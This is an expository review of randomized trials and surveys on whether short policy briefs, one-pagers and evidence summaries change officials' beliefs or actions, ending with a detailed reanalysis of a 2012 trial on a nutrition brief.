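# Do short policy briefs change officials' beliefs? The experimental evidence and what it implies for briefings on AI risk

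## What a policy brief is and how its effects are tested

A policy brief is a document of a few pages that sets out the evidence on one policy question for non-specialists. Think tanks, universities, charities, government agencies and international bodies such as the World Health Organization publish briefs on subjects from breast-cancer screening to the risks of advanced AI. They write for public decision-makers and the staff who read for them. Four in five think tanks surveyed across Latin America, Africa and Asia produced some form of brief, according to On Think Tanks' *Should think tanks write policy briefs?* (2012). Publishers hope that an official will read the brief, form a better-informed view and act on it, but hardly anyone tested this experimentally before the 2010s.

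### Briefs, one-pagers and evidence summaries

Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, define a policy brief as a concise standalone document that presents the evidence on a specific policy issue without jargon. The hardest of these requirements is that the brief stand alone, meaning the reader should be able to follow the case without reading the underlying research.

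Beyond that, there is little agreement. Derstroff, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making*, compared 67 guides to writing briefs and found recommended lengths from one page to about 28, most commonly two to eight. Some guides treat a brief as a digest of evidence, others as a way to push a particular choice. Very few showed any sign that anyone had tested their advice, and only four recommended evaluating the result.

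The one-pager is at the short end of this range and usually argues for something. In *How to Write a One pager*, Futures Without Violence, an American charity, describes it as one or two pages covering the background, the key facts, a recommended action and the people who would benefit. Staff use material from it when they brief their bosses or draft speeches. ISTE's *How to Create a One-Pager for Policymakers*, written for advocates of technology in education, recommends bringing the page to a meeting and leaving it behind. Policymakers and their staff also use one-pagers to find experts to call later, according to *Creating an Issue Brief or One-Pager about Your Research* (2025), a guide from IHPI, the University of Michigan's health policy institute.

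An evidence summary is a short, plain-language account of a study or systematic review, and it may include recommendations. A systematic review collects and weighs all the research on a question using a method fixed in advance. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, note that evidence summaries usually cover a single review, while a policy brief may draw on several and add costs or local context. According to *How Can We Support the Use of Systematic Reviews in Policymaking?*, a brief also starts with a policy issue, "not with the reviews that researchers happen to have produced".

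People use these labels loosely. The brief that Beynon and colleagues tested summarised a single systematic review on farming programmes and child nutrition, so by the stricter definition it was an evidence summary laid out as a brief. The review was inconclusive, which left readers with little to act on. A brief written for a decision that someone had to make might have had different effects.

### Two surveys that disagreed

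Before anyone ran a trial, the evidence for briefs came from surveys asking people whether they liked them. *Policy briefs as a communication tool for development research* (Jones and Walsh, 2008) reported an international survey by the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, and the science news site SciDev.Net, in which 79% of respondents rated briefs as valuable. That figure covers all respondents, though later writers, including Beynon and colleagues, repeated it as the share of *policymakers*. About 113 of the 617 responses (18.3%) came from policymakers. Most of the rest came from researchers and professional intermediaries, whose job is partly to produce and circulate this kind of document. Critics also complained that some of the questions were leading.

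A second survey was less favourable to briefs. In 2011 the Think Tank Initiative, a programme of Canada's International Development Research Centre, published the views of senior policy people in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia on which formats helped them most. Printed reports came first and briefs came last. TASCHA, a research group at the University of Washington, reproduces the question in its post *Knowledge mobilization*. Respondents could pick up to three items from a list of nine, which included briefs, statistical databases, full reports, face-to-face meetings and advice from individual experts. Someone who finds briefs valuable could easily leave them out of a top three, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

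The research firm GlobeScan later asked a looser question, letting people select every source they used. In the South Asian results of its *Think Tank Initiative 2018 Policy Community Survey* (2018), briefs ranked fourth of nine sources, with 64% of respondents using them. Among government officials, 61% of unelected ones used briefs, but only 34% of elected ones did. These groups were tiny (38 and 35 people, respectively), and GlobeScan warns that its sample does not represent the policy community. Still, the difference is a reason to distrust any single figure for what "policymakers" think of briefs.

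None of these surveys could show whether briefs change beliefs, because they measured approval. *Use and effectiveness of policy briefs as a knowledge transfer tool*, a review of 22 studies across 35 countries, found that people generally consider briefs useful, credible and easy to understand, but a reader can easily think all of that about a brief without changing any opinions.

### From delivery to action

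For a brief to work as its writer intends, it has to arrive, and the official or a staff member has to open it. The reader then has to understand the main point, believe it, and act on it, in that order. Beynon and colleagues describe much the same sequence, ending in a change in policy or practice, but doubt that readers move through it neatly. Drawing on older research into mass media, they point out that people choose what to read partly by whether they expect to agree with it, interpret facts to fit what they already think, and remember messages they agree with longer.

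Readers drop out at every step, and the losses compound. This table uses invented numbers to show how that could happen with a brief that a think tank emails to 1,000 officials.

| Step | Share who get past it (invented) | Officials left |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 80% | 800 |
| Opened | 25% | 200 |
| Understood | 60% | 120 |
| Believed (changed their view to fit) | 20% | 24 |
| Acted on (raised it with a minister, say) | 25% | 6 |

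Only six of the 1,000 officials act, although no single rate here is very low. Clearer prose that raised understanding from 60% to 90% would add three more, and doubling the share who open the email would add six. If a researcher sat the same 1,000 officials down, made sure they read the brief and then questioned them, 120 would have changed their minds, compared with 24 when the think tank emailed it, even if the brief persuaded its readers at the same rate in both cases.

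Officials can also act on a brief without understanding it or being convinced by it. An official may forward a brief after a glance at the title, or send a colleague a brief whose conclusion she rejects. If a tenth of the 80 officials in the example who opened the brief and missed its point forward it anyway, that makes eight forwards from people who misread the brief, compared with six actions from people it convinced. Some participants in the 2012 trial, interviewed afterwards, remembered the opposite of the intended message. *Passing on the Hot Potato*, an article drawn from the same trial, concludes that some of these alternative routes to action could subvert the brief's purpose. The number of forwards or downloads is therefore a poor measure of whether a brief has persuaded anybody.

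### What a trial does

To measure a brief's effect, researchers randomly choose which officials receive it. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so any later gap larger than chance would produce must come from the brief. Comparing officials who chose to read the brief with those who did not would mix its effect with their prior interest, because people who open a brief on child nutrition already care about child nutrition.

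What the control group receives also matters. People who know they are being studied may behave differently (the Hawthorne effect), and answering a questionnaire about nutrition may prompt them to read about the subject. Beynon and colleagues therefore gave their control group a placebo brief, a document of similar length and format about the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' development targets for 2015. Both groups received a brief and answered the same questions, and only the brief's content differed. If a widely reported nutrition study had come out during the experiment, it would have reached both groups alike.

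Most trials of briefs are survey experiments, which make the comparison within a questionnaire and record respondents' answers. This is about the only practical way to measure beliefs, but respondents have already agreed to take part and expect to read something, so these trials miss officials who would never open or read a brief. Field experiments send the brief to officials during their ordinary work and usually record what they do, such as whether they open the email, ask for a meeting, or adopt the policy. They therefore account for officials who ignore the brief, but they seldom measure what officials believe after receiving it.

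Self-reported action falls between the two. Participants may want to look busy or to give the researchers the result they seem to want. To check for the first problem, Beynon and colleagues asked participants before the trial whether they knew the work of several nutrition experts, one of whom did not exist. Between 3% and 6% of each group claimed to know the fictitious expert's work, compared with 20% to 23% for a real expert. That suggests some boasting or confusion over names, but not enough to seriously distort the data. The researchers were more concerned that asking people what they intended to do, and later what they had done, may have led some to act and others to exaggerate.

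A placebo brief solves part of this problem. If everyone overstates how much they share research, the overstatement appears in both groups and cancels out. But a placebo brief can't correct for people who try to please the researchers in their answers about the subject of the real brief. Someone who has just read that the evidence for a farming programme is weak can guess what the researchers expect to hear about that programme, unlike someone who read the placebo brief on the Millennium Development Goals. Observed actions, such as a logged meeting or a policy in force, are much harder to fake.

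A field experiment can measure a brief's effect on everyone offered it or only on those who opened it. Suppose, in the invented example, that another 1,000 officials received a placebo brief and four of them raised the issue with a minister for reasons of their own. In the group that got the real brief, ten would raise it, four who would have done so anyway and six because of the brief. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between everyone offered the brief and everyone offered the placebo, whether or not they opened it. Here it is 1.0% minus 0.4%, or 0.6 percentage points. Among the 200 who opened the brief, the effect is three percentage points. Both numbers are correct, but a campaigner who cannot make officials open an email should plan around the smaller one. Comparing openers directly with non-openers would bring back the bias that the lottery removed.

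Small effects are also hard to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Beynon and colleagues calculated that 200 people split into two equal groups would give them 80% power only for a difference of at least 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). On a belief scale from 0 to 5, they would probably have missed a shift of less than about 0.4 to 0.7 of a point. Effects on rare actions require much larger trials. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 3,000 officials in each group to reliably detect a difference between ten in 1,000 taking an action and four in 1,000 taking it, and that total of 6,000 is more than the membership of any national parliament. A finding of "no significant effect" from a few hundred people may only mean that the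 trial was too small.

A more basic objection is that nobody sensible relies on a brief alone. On Think Tanks argues that a brief helps mainly as a reminder of a conversation. If so, testing the brief by itself understates its usefulness. Beynon and colleagues accept that most organisations plan to do more than send a document, but reply that those organisations also post their briefs online, where strangers read them without any such conversation. That seems a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the results apply to briefs read without any personal contact. A brief handed over by a trusted adviser is a different treatment.

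### Who takes part

Ministers rarely fill in questionnaires for researchers, so these trials mostly recruit other people. Petkovic and colleagues searched more than 11,000 references for trials of evidence summaries aimed at health policymakers and found six. Only one recruited state legislators, along with legislative staff and executive administrators. The others studied Canadian public health departments, health professionals in Kenya, people who write or use clinical guidelines (two trials), and the development readers of the 2012 trial.

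That last group shows how much a sample can differ from the people a brief is meant for. Beynon and colleagues invited more than 75,000 people from research mailing lists, and 807 signed up, about 1%. Four in five held a master's degree or a doctorate. About 60% worked for aid organisations or NGOs, and another 20% worked in academia. Half rated their influence on government decisions about agriculture and nutrition at 2 or lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers could not say in which direction this biased their findings. Volunteers might be harder to persuade than the average official if they have firm opinions, or easier if they are fond of research.

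Another difference is that an aid worker loses nothing by changing her mind about home gardens, while a minister may have defended the programme in public and belongs to a party with a position on it. Ministers also see mostly what their advisers choose to pass on. City councillors are more like ministers because they too answer to voters, but they decide smaller questions and usually have fewer advisers filtering what they read. Results on whether readers understood a brief probably apply to ministers better than results on whether they acted on it.

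Even legislative staff, who seem the best stand-in for legislators because they work beside them and often read for them, can judge a brief differently. Only one trial, by Brownson and colleagues in 2011, included both groups. Petkovic and colleagues report that legislators in that trial gave a brief built on state-level statistics 4.1 out of 5 for how likely they were to use it. Staff gave it 2.5, their lowest mark for any version, and preferred one built around personal stories. Staff might therefore screen out a brief that would have suited the legislator.

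## Whether officials open a brief, and what its format changes

*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) cites an older survey in which policymakers said they read in detail 27% of what they receive and never get to another 35%. These are the policymakers' own estimates, and they cover everything they receive, including reports someone asked for. Researchers who track unsolicited briefs from strangers find far lower reading rates.

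### Emailing almost every state legislator

*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on 94% of American state legislators. A university researcher emailed each legislator by name in March 2021 and again two weeks later. The emails summarised the evidence on adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse, neglect and witnessing violence at home, and on the mental illness and addiction that can follow. They also offered a consultation and linked to a one-page brief. The first email reached 6,509 legislators and the second 6,153, a total of 12,662 deliveries.

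The subject line, email text and brief changed together across three versions. One version gave figures for the legislator's own state and estimates of what child maltreatment costs that state's child welfare, special education and criminal justice systems. Another gave the state figures without the costs. The control version gave national figures, also without costs. An invisible one-pixel image recorded whether anyone opened the email, and a personal link recorded whether anyone went on to the brief. Staff may have done either, so the rates describe offices rather than individual legislators.

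| | State data and costs | State data only | National data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the first email | 22.8% | 14.9% | 18.5% |
| Opened the second email | 20.9% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| Clicked through to the brief, first email | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Clicked through to the brief, second email | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Fewer than one office in five opened either email, taking the versions together, and about one in 30 went on to the brief the first time. Open rates for the version with costs were between four and eight percentage points higher than for the others. Purtle and colleagues credit the words "economic impact" in the subject line, since a recipient sees the subject line before anything else. (They describe the largest gap as 42.6%, which comes from dividing eight points by the average of the two rates.)

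The better subject line got more people to open the email, but the share of all offices that reached the brief hardly differed. In the group whose first email mentioned costs, about one opener in seven clicked through to the brief, compared with more than one in five in the group that got state data alone. Requests for a consultation also hardly differed and were very rare, with 16 after the first email and 22 after the second. Because most people who opened the email saw nothing else, Purtle and colleagues advise writers to put their most important findings in the email itself. This seems right, since a think tank that puts its whole case in the attachment would reach only about 3% of its mailing list.

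It is less certain that mentioning costs raised the open rate at all. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to a version so that legislators in the same state wouldn't compare different ones. But legislators in the same state behaved alike, so the fifty states provided much less information than 6,509 unconnected people would have. Allowing for this barely changed the estimate but made it very uncertain. For the first email, the odds that a legislator opened the version with costs were 1.21 times the odds for the national version, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 2.66. That range includes both a substantial fall and a large rise.

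Purtle and colleagues treat the simpler analysis as the main one because no trial can recruit more than 50 states. They calculate that the stricter analysis would reliably detect only an odds ratio of 6.42 or more. That limitation doesn't make the simpler analysis correct. Some mail servers block the hidden image, and if a whole legislature uses such a server, every member is counted as a non-opener. With about 17 states per version, a few such legislatures in one group could by themselves produce a gap of several points. The researchers reply that randomization should spread this kind of error evenly. It does so on average, but with only 50 states the groups could still differ by chance. The low click rate is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing states, although some account settings may have kept clicks from being recorded too.

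Democrats and Republicans responded differently to the versions of the first email. Among Democrats, 28.4% opened it when it mentioned costs and 19.3% when it gave national figures. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4% and 17.8%. Republicans were less likely to open the email with state figures alone (11.3%) than the one with national figures. The test for these differences did not account for clustering by state, so the same caution applies. In the stricter analysis, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to open the first email (22.7% against 15.3%) and to click through to the brief (4.5% against 2.1%).

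Officials' stated preferences about what to read are evidently a poor guide to what they will open. In a 2017 survey, before the trial, state legislators, especially Republicans, rated local relevance and economic evidence as extremely important in material about mental health and addiction. In the trial, the state figures did not raise open rates, and the cost figures appealed to Democrats, if to anyone.

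An open rate just under 20% is not unusual for this kind of mail. *Dissemination of Evidence by Cochrane Public Health Europe in German-Speaking Countries* reports open rates from 10.9% to 39.3%, with a median of 26.0%, for 15 mailings about reviews from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health research. The mailings went to people with a stake in public health in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The study was not randomized, so these figures can't show why some mailings had higher open rates than others.

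### Offering legislators their own voters' opinions

Perhaps few legislators work on child maltreatment, and they would pay more attention to something that affected their own careers. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) tested an offer that should have been especially tempting. They invited 2,346 state legislators to a free website with estimates of their own constituents' views on issues such as abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. Earlier research had found that legislators often misjudge these views badly.

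In the first of two field experiments, the researchers sent three rounds of emails and made a round of phone calls. They gave each legislator a personal link and password, and stressed in the invitation that the data came from a large academic survey not backed by any party or lobby. Only 11% of legislators logged in (14% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans). In the second experiment, 2.3% logged in.

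Kalla and Porter also tested whether the few legislators who looked had learned anything. They randomly gave some legislators figures for their own district and others a placebo, the figures for their region of the United States. There are only four such regions, so the placebo contained very little information about any one district. The researchers could then compare the two groups among legislators who logged in, rather than comparing those who logged in with those who stayed away. Each legislator also saw data on only four of eight issues, so the other four could be used for comparison too.

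At least two weeks after the last invitation, an academic with no visible link to the website asked the legislators to guess what share of their constituents supported each policy. In the first experiment, guesses were off by an average of 17.5 percentage points on issues where legislators had access to district figures, 15.8 points where they had regional figures and 17.9 points where they had none. Access to the figures made no detectable difference to accuracy, and the second experiment did not change that conclusion.

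Elected officials may resist factual information, as Kalla and Porter suggest, but the data have other possible explanations. Only 22% of the legislators who logged in for the first experiment answered the later survey (fewer than about 60 people, by these percentages), and the results couldn't rule out an improvement of six points, which is a third of the typical error. Legislators could also have glanced at the page without taking in the numbers, or believed them and forgotten them two weeks later. Resistance, inattention and forgetting would all produce the same result here, but a campaigner would need a different remedy for each.

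The legislators who answered claimed to want this information. Two-thirds said that if they had polling data, they would be more likely to follow their constituents' preferences than to try to change them.

### Stories or statistics

Guides to writing briefs often recommend personal stories, local figures and striking graphics. Two trials have tested some of this advice on officials.

Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016) describe the older trial, by Brownson and colleagues (2011), in *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, an earlier publication of their review. During 2009, Brownson's team sent a brief arguing for breast-cancer screening to legislators, legislative staff and executive-branch administrators in six American states. The brief had four versions, each combining either personal stories or statistics with either state or local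 data. The versions were similar. The story versions had two personal stories, the statistical versions had two statements with percentages, and the third and fourth pages were identical in every copy.

Average ratings for clarity and credibility fell between 4.1 and 4.7 out of 5 for all 12 combinations of reader and version. Stories and statistics also got almost the same overall ratings for how likely readers were to use the brief, at 3.3 to 3.4. But legislators and staff differed, as mentioned earlier. With state data, legislators rated the statistics one point above the stories, while staff rated the stories 0.9 points above the statistics. Administrators showed no statistically clear preference.

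This is the main experimental support for the common advice to tailor a brief to its reader, and it is weak. About 35% of those approached took part, which gave the trial 291 respondents, or around 24 per combination on average. The confidence interval for the legislators' favourite version ran from 3.6 to 4.6. The review by Petkovic and colleagues contains no other trial that can confirm the pattern.

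Dodson and colleagues ran the newer trial in early 2022 with elected officials from American counties, towns and cities. Their brief argued that local governments should use zoning and development rules to reduce obesity, for instance by making it easier to walk. The standard version presented the evidence in plain language. A "risk-framing" version turned the statistics into more familiar comparisons and pictures. A story version followed two people in similar situations, one in an area zoned only for single-family houses and the other in an area zoned for mixed uses. The fourth version combined the story with the reframed statistics. Each official saw one version in an online questionnaire and then rated it on seven statements. The table gives the share who agreed with each of four of those statements.

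| | Standard | Reframed statistics | Story | Story and reframed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information was believable | 80.5% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| It affected me emotionally | 25.6% | 28.4% | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| It gave a strong reason for local governments to act | 58.5% | 51.9% | 31.7% | 42.2% |
| I am likely to use the information | 42.7% | 46.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% |

Only the third row shows differences larger than chance would easily produce, and this holds after correcting for the seven questions asked. Officials who read the story found it about as believable as other officials found the versions they read, but they were 27 percentage points less likely than readers of the standard version to say it gave a strong reason to act. This may be because an anecdote about two residents gives a councillor little to cite when a colleague objects. Dodson and colleagues recommend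 stories for raising awareness of an issue because they say the story affected readers more emotionally. Their test doesn't support this, since differences as large as those in the second row would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time.

Stories may also divide readers by party. Purtle and colleagues describe a survey experiment in which fictional stories about affected families lowered support for childcare policies among Republican state legislators and raised it among Democrats. Adding a story to a brief for legislators from both parties could therefore put off as many readers as it persuades.

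The trial was small and could have missed real differences between the versions. The researchers invited 7,950 officials and 331 finished, about 4%, and nearly half of these were 67 or older. With about 80 people per version, the trial could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 20 percentage points or more in how many said they would use the brief. All four versions were also unusually good. The researchers refined them with communication specialists and tested them on an advisory board, whereas the 100 obesity briefs in a review they cite averaged five pages and a first-year university reading level. The trial therefore helps in choosing between careful briefs, but it didn't measure how much better a careful brief is than a bad one.

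Dodson and colleagues emphasize local data most. Some 92% of officials said data on local impact were important in deciding what to work on, and their odds of saying they would use the brief were about seven times those of other officials. But the researchers never varied the local data, so this is only a correlation between two answers from the same people. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.9 to 53, because just 25 officials rated local data as less than important. Purtle and colleagues, who did randomize local figures, found no benefit in open rates or clicks. So far, the evidence for local figures is mainly that officials say they like them. An official may still find them useful once she is reading, and they are sensible to include.

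### Liking, clicking and believing

Ratings, clicks and beliefs are separate outcomes, but people who write about briefs often treat one as a measure of another. The trials by Brownson and by Dodson measured what readers thought of the document. Purtle and colleagues measured whether anyone opened it, and never asked legislators what they thought about childhood adversity before or after. Even when officials rate whether a brief is believable, they are judging the document, not reporting their views on the issue. In the obesity trial, three-quarters of officials found the brief believable, while fewer than half thought it gave a strong reason to act.

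A trial in Kenya shows that readers can prefer a format without a clear gain in understanding. Opiyo and colleagues (2013), as summarised by Petkovic and colleagues, gave health professionals with a role in policy either a full systematic review or one of two shorter treatments of it. One of these was a "graded entry" package, which began with a short summary, followed by a fuller account and then the review. Readers rated the package as more valuable and accessible than the review alone, but they had no statistically significant advantage on questions about what the research had found.

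Format can make a large difference to understanding when it changes what the reader has to work out. Two trials in the same review compared versions of summary-of-findings tables, which give a review's main results and how far to trust them. Most participants wrote or used medical guidelines, so they were more familiar with such tables than a typical official. In one trial, a redesigned table added a column showing the difference in risk between treated and untreated patients. The share of readers who could correctly state that difference was 63 percentage points higher than with the standard table. In the other, 58% of readers correctly identified the period a risk estimate covered when the period was given in the table itself, compared with 11% when it was given only in a footnote.

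These gains are much larger than any found in the trials of stories and statistics, and the method is simply to print the number the reader needs where she will see it. But a reader who can state the risk correctly may still not think it is worth spending money on.

### What the reviews conclude

The six trials that Petkovic and colleagues found were too different to combine into one estimate. Two trials, with 399 participants in total, measured use in decisions. Four, with 676 in total, measured knowledge, understanding or beliefs. The reviewers found "little to no difference" for both kinds of outcome, although they thought summaries were probably easier to understand than full reviews. They rated most of this evidence as moderately certain, meaning that further research could well change the answer. Two of the six trials also lost or failed to recruit a large share of their participants.

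Most of the trials compared one format with another, or a summary with the full review. Such a trial finds no difference whether both versions persuade readers equally well or neither persuades anyone, so this verdict doesn't prove that briefs don't work.

One trial in the review measured decisions and came close to having a control group without the information. Dobbins and colleagues (2009) worked with Canadian public health departments for 18 months. All the departments had access to an online library of research. Some also received seven emails, each about a systematic review on promoting healthy weight in children, with links to a short summary and the full text. A third group received the emails and help from a full-time specialist in applying research. None of this significantly changed how much staff said they relied on evidence. But the departments that got the emails but no specialist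 ended with an average of 1.67 more evidence-based policies and programmes than they started with, while the other two groups had about the same number as before.

That result is encouraging for anyone who sends summaries by email, but it is hard to explain. If the emails led departments to adopt policies, adding a specialist shouldn't have cancelled the effect. One explanation in the trial report is that the emails worked best in departments that already valued research. Chance is another possibility, because the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.37 to 2.97. The participants were also health department staff and managers who ran such programmes, a far more receptive audience than a legislature.

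Newer reviews have added little evidence on effects. *Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies*, an overview of systematic reviews, looked at ways of getting research to health policymakers and managers. Where no systematic review existed for a method, the reviewers searched for individual studies, found no relevant ones, and used reviews about health professionals and patients instead.

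Most work published in 2026 is about how to make a brief, such as the comparison of guides by Derstroff and colleagues. *Components and methodology of evidence briefs for policy* searched for ways to assess briefs, covering 2009 to 2024, and found four methodological studies or tools and five reports or guidelines. One of these, from Brazil's health ministry, is a checklist of 21 questions. Such a checklist can catch a brief that misreports its evidence or omits an option, but it doesn't show whether reading the brief will change anyone's mind.

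Of the six trials that Petkovic and colleagues reviewed, only the 2012 trial by Beynon and colleagues both used a placebo brief and asked readers what they believed about the evidence.

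## The 2012 trial of a three-page brief: opinions formed, opinions kept

Three organisations that fund or produce research on aid ran this trial: the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), and Norad, Norway's aid agency. The full results appeared in 2012, and the same four researchers later published a journal version, *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013). The team concluded that the brief helped some readers form an opinion, but found "no evidence of a change in prior beliefs". The detailed tables support the first finding well, but the second less firmly.

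### What the readers received

The brief was the first issue of a 3ie series called Evidence Matters. It summarised a systematic review of farming programmes meant to improve children's nutrition, such as home gardens, small fisheries, dairy development and bio-fortification (breeding crops to contain more vitamins or minerals). The reviewers found that these programmes lead families to produce and eat more of the promoted food, and that home gardens in particular raise vitamin A intake. They found little or no effect on children's nutritional status, but the studies were too weak to rule out an effect. A careful reader should therefore have concluded that the programmes were unproven rather than ineffective.

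Beynon and colleagues randomly assigned their 807 volunteers to four groups of about 200. One group received the placebo brief on the Millennium Development Goals, and another received the basic three-page brief. A third received the basic brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, who was director of IDS and a co-author of the review. The fourth received the same brief and opinion piece, but the piece was credited to an unnamed IDS research fellow. Any difference between the last two groups would therefore come from the name alone.

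Participants filled in online questionnaires a week before the brief arrived, right after reading it, and again one week and three months later. For each programme, they said whether it works ("yes", "sometimes", "no" or "don't know") and rated the strength of the evidence from weak (1) to very strong (4), or answered "don't know".

One of the researchers, Edoardo Masset, had led the systematic review, and 3ie published the brief and paid for the trial. The researchers had good reason to hope the brief would work, which makes their modest conclusions easier to trust.

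### Readers without an opinion formed one

Before the trial, just over half of the participants had no view on the strength of the evidence for bio-fortification, and about a third had none on home gardens. Compared with the placebo, the brief raised the share of participants with an opinion on the evidence by 27 percentage points for bio-fortification, 20 for small fisheries, 17 for home gardens and 11 for dairy development. The rise for dairy could be due to chance (p = 0.099), but the other three almost certainly aren't.

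Fewer readers formed a new opinion on whether the programmes *work*. The share with an opinion rose by 22 points for bio-fortification but did not clearly rise for the others. Most people already had a view on whether home gardens work, so there was less room for an increase.

The questionnaires also covered breastfeeding, deworming and cash transfers, none of which the brief discussed. Opinions on these topics changed no more among the brief's readers than in the placebo group, so the brief had not simply made people more willing to give an opinion.

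The new opinions were also fairly accurate. Beynon and colleagues set out in advance how they would answer the questions based on the review. The table compares their answers with the average ratings of readers who went from "don't know" to an opinion and of readers who had an opinion all along.

| | Researchers' own rating | New opinion, after the brief | Existing opinion, before | Existing opinion, after |
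|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for bio-fortification (1 to 4) | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Evidence for home gardens (1 to 4) | 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Bio-fortification works (1 to 3) | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Home gardens work (1 to 3) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

On home gardens, readers with no earlier opinion ended up at exactly the level the researchers thought the evidence supported. Readers who already had an opinion started well above that level and stayed above it. On whether the programmes work, the two groups differed much less, and even those with no earlier opinion were more optimistic than the researchers.

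### Did anyone change their mind?

In the table, people with an existing opinion lowered their ratings of the evidence by about 0.3 of a point, which is hard to reconcile with "no evidence of a change". Other figures in the 2012 report seem to contradict the claim more directly. Compared with the placebo group, average ratings of the evidence for bio-fortification fell in all three groups that read a brief, by 0.44 of a point with the basic brief, 0.67 with Haddad's named piece and 0.46 with the unnamed one. Only the 0.67 fall is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the other two narrowly miss it (p = 0.065 and 0.062).

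Beynon and colleagues nonetheless write that the brief had no significant effect on average ratings of the evidence. They appear to rely on a table that pools the three versions and shows bio-fortification ratings rising by 0.27. Ratings fell by about half a point for each version, so the pooled effect can't be a rise. The same table gives 0.27 a few rows higher as the increase in the share of readers with an opinion, so the figure is almost certainly a copying error, and the figures for the separate versions are the ones to use.

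But the average rating can fall without anyone changing their mind. It covers everyone who has an opinion at the time, and the brief led many new people to form one and give low ratings. Suppose 49 of 100 readers start with a view on bio-fortification and rate the evidence 2.7 on average. The brief leads another 27 to form a view, and their ratings average 1.9. The average for all 76 is then 2.4, about 0.3 lower, even though none of the original 49 changed their rating.

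These numbers are close to the trial's real ones, so newcomers probably account for about half the fall in bio-fortification ratings. A World Bank blog post on the trial attributes the whole effect to readers who had expressed no opinion beforehand. But if the ratings of the 49 also drop from 2.7 to 2.4, as those of the trial's participants did, the overall fall is nearly 0.5, which fits the results for the three versions better.

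It is unclear whether the brief caused that drop among people who already had a view. The researchers give no matching figure for placebo readers who started with one, and people's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice. There is some sign that this happened. Among the few participants who completed all four questionnaires, ratings of the evidence for home gardens fell by 0.38 between the first and second even without the brief, and the brief made no detectable difference. For bio-fortification, the brief may have lowered ratings a little further (by 0.14, p = 0.105).

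The trial was also too small to settle whether the brief changed existing opinions. Only about 150 readers of the brief and 50 placebo readers both had an earlier view on bio-fortification and answered the questionnaire right after reading. With groups of that size, the trial would reliably detect a difference of nearly half a point but could easily miss one of 0.3. The team therefore found no evidence of a change, but could not rule out a small one. The brief clearly created opinions, and it may also have shifted existing ones slightly, though by much too little to bring them into line with the review.

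### Why existing opinions held

Participants who had rated the evidence for home gardens as very strong found the brief more convincing than other readers did, by about half a point on a five-point scale, even though it challenged their view. They also rated its methods and evidence more highly. Beynon and colleagues conclude that readers seem to approve of research that challenges their beliefs but keep those beliefs anyway.

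More mundane explanations are possible. Some people give high marks to everything, including farming programmes and documents about them. Others may not have noticed that the brief's conclusions differed from their own. The researchers interviewed five participants who had kept an overly favourable view throughout. Two worked in other fields and barely remembered the brief. Two others remembered it better but didn't realise that its conclusions were more cautious than their own.

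The fifth did notice. He said that his view came from experience, and that the brief had shown him a shortage of data for or against bio-fortification, which didn't disprove it. This is reasonable, because a summary reporting that formal studies are few and weak gives a practitioner who has watched a programme work little reason to think that it fails. The summary should still lower his opinion of the published evidence, and ratings of the evidence did fall further than ratings of effectiveness.

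Many readers missed the point. Right after reading, participants described the key message in their own words, and the researchers analysed 90 of these answers. The brief's first page said that bio-fortification can help but is not yet a proven solution. Eight answers included this message and another eight got it wrong, for instance by calling bio-fortification proven. The most common answer, from 28 people, was another of the brief's messages, that policymakers should insist on proper evaluation before paying for programmes. But 26 named the general problem of child malnutrition, ten of them without mentioning anything else, and at least one person copied out the first line.

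This makes it harder to conclude that readers were stubborn. A reader who thinks the brief endorsed bio-fortification has no reason to revise a favourable opinion of it. The trial can't distinguish people who understood the message and resisted it from people who never understood it, and a brief with a simpler finding might have changed more opinions.

### Sharing was common, but the placebo group shared too

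The questionnaires listed eleven things a reader might do next. Immediately after reading the brief, participants were most inclined to tell someone about its message, reread it or send it on. They were least inclined to change their organisation's policies, commission research or write a blog post.

| Average intention (1 = no, 2 = maybe, 3 = yes) | Placebo brief | Nutrition brief |
|---|---|---|
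| Tell someone the key message | 2.24 | 2.44 |
| Send the brief to someone | 2.19 | 2.34 |
| Look for more information on the studies | 2.26 | 2.11 |
| Change current policy or practice | 1.65 | 1.68 |
| Commission new research | 1.65 | 1.51 |

Beynon and colleagues treat most of these gaps as significant, but their test statistics are about twice as large as their averages, spreads and sample sizes imply. When the statistics are recalculated from those numbers, only the gap for telling someone passes the usual threshold for significance. With eleven actions compared, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

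A week later, readers of the two briefs reported doing much the same things. Readers of the nutrition brief were slightly more likely to have told someone about it or sent it on, but the difference could have been due to chance. The averages for changing policy or practice were 1.26 for the nutrition brief and 1.27 for the placebo. The only clear difference was that placebo readers were more likely to have looked up other research on their brief's topic, perhaps because it left them with more questions.

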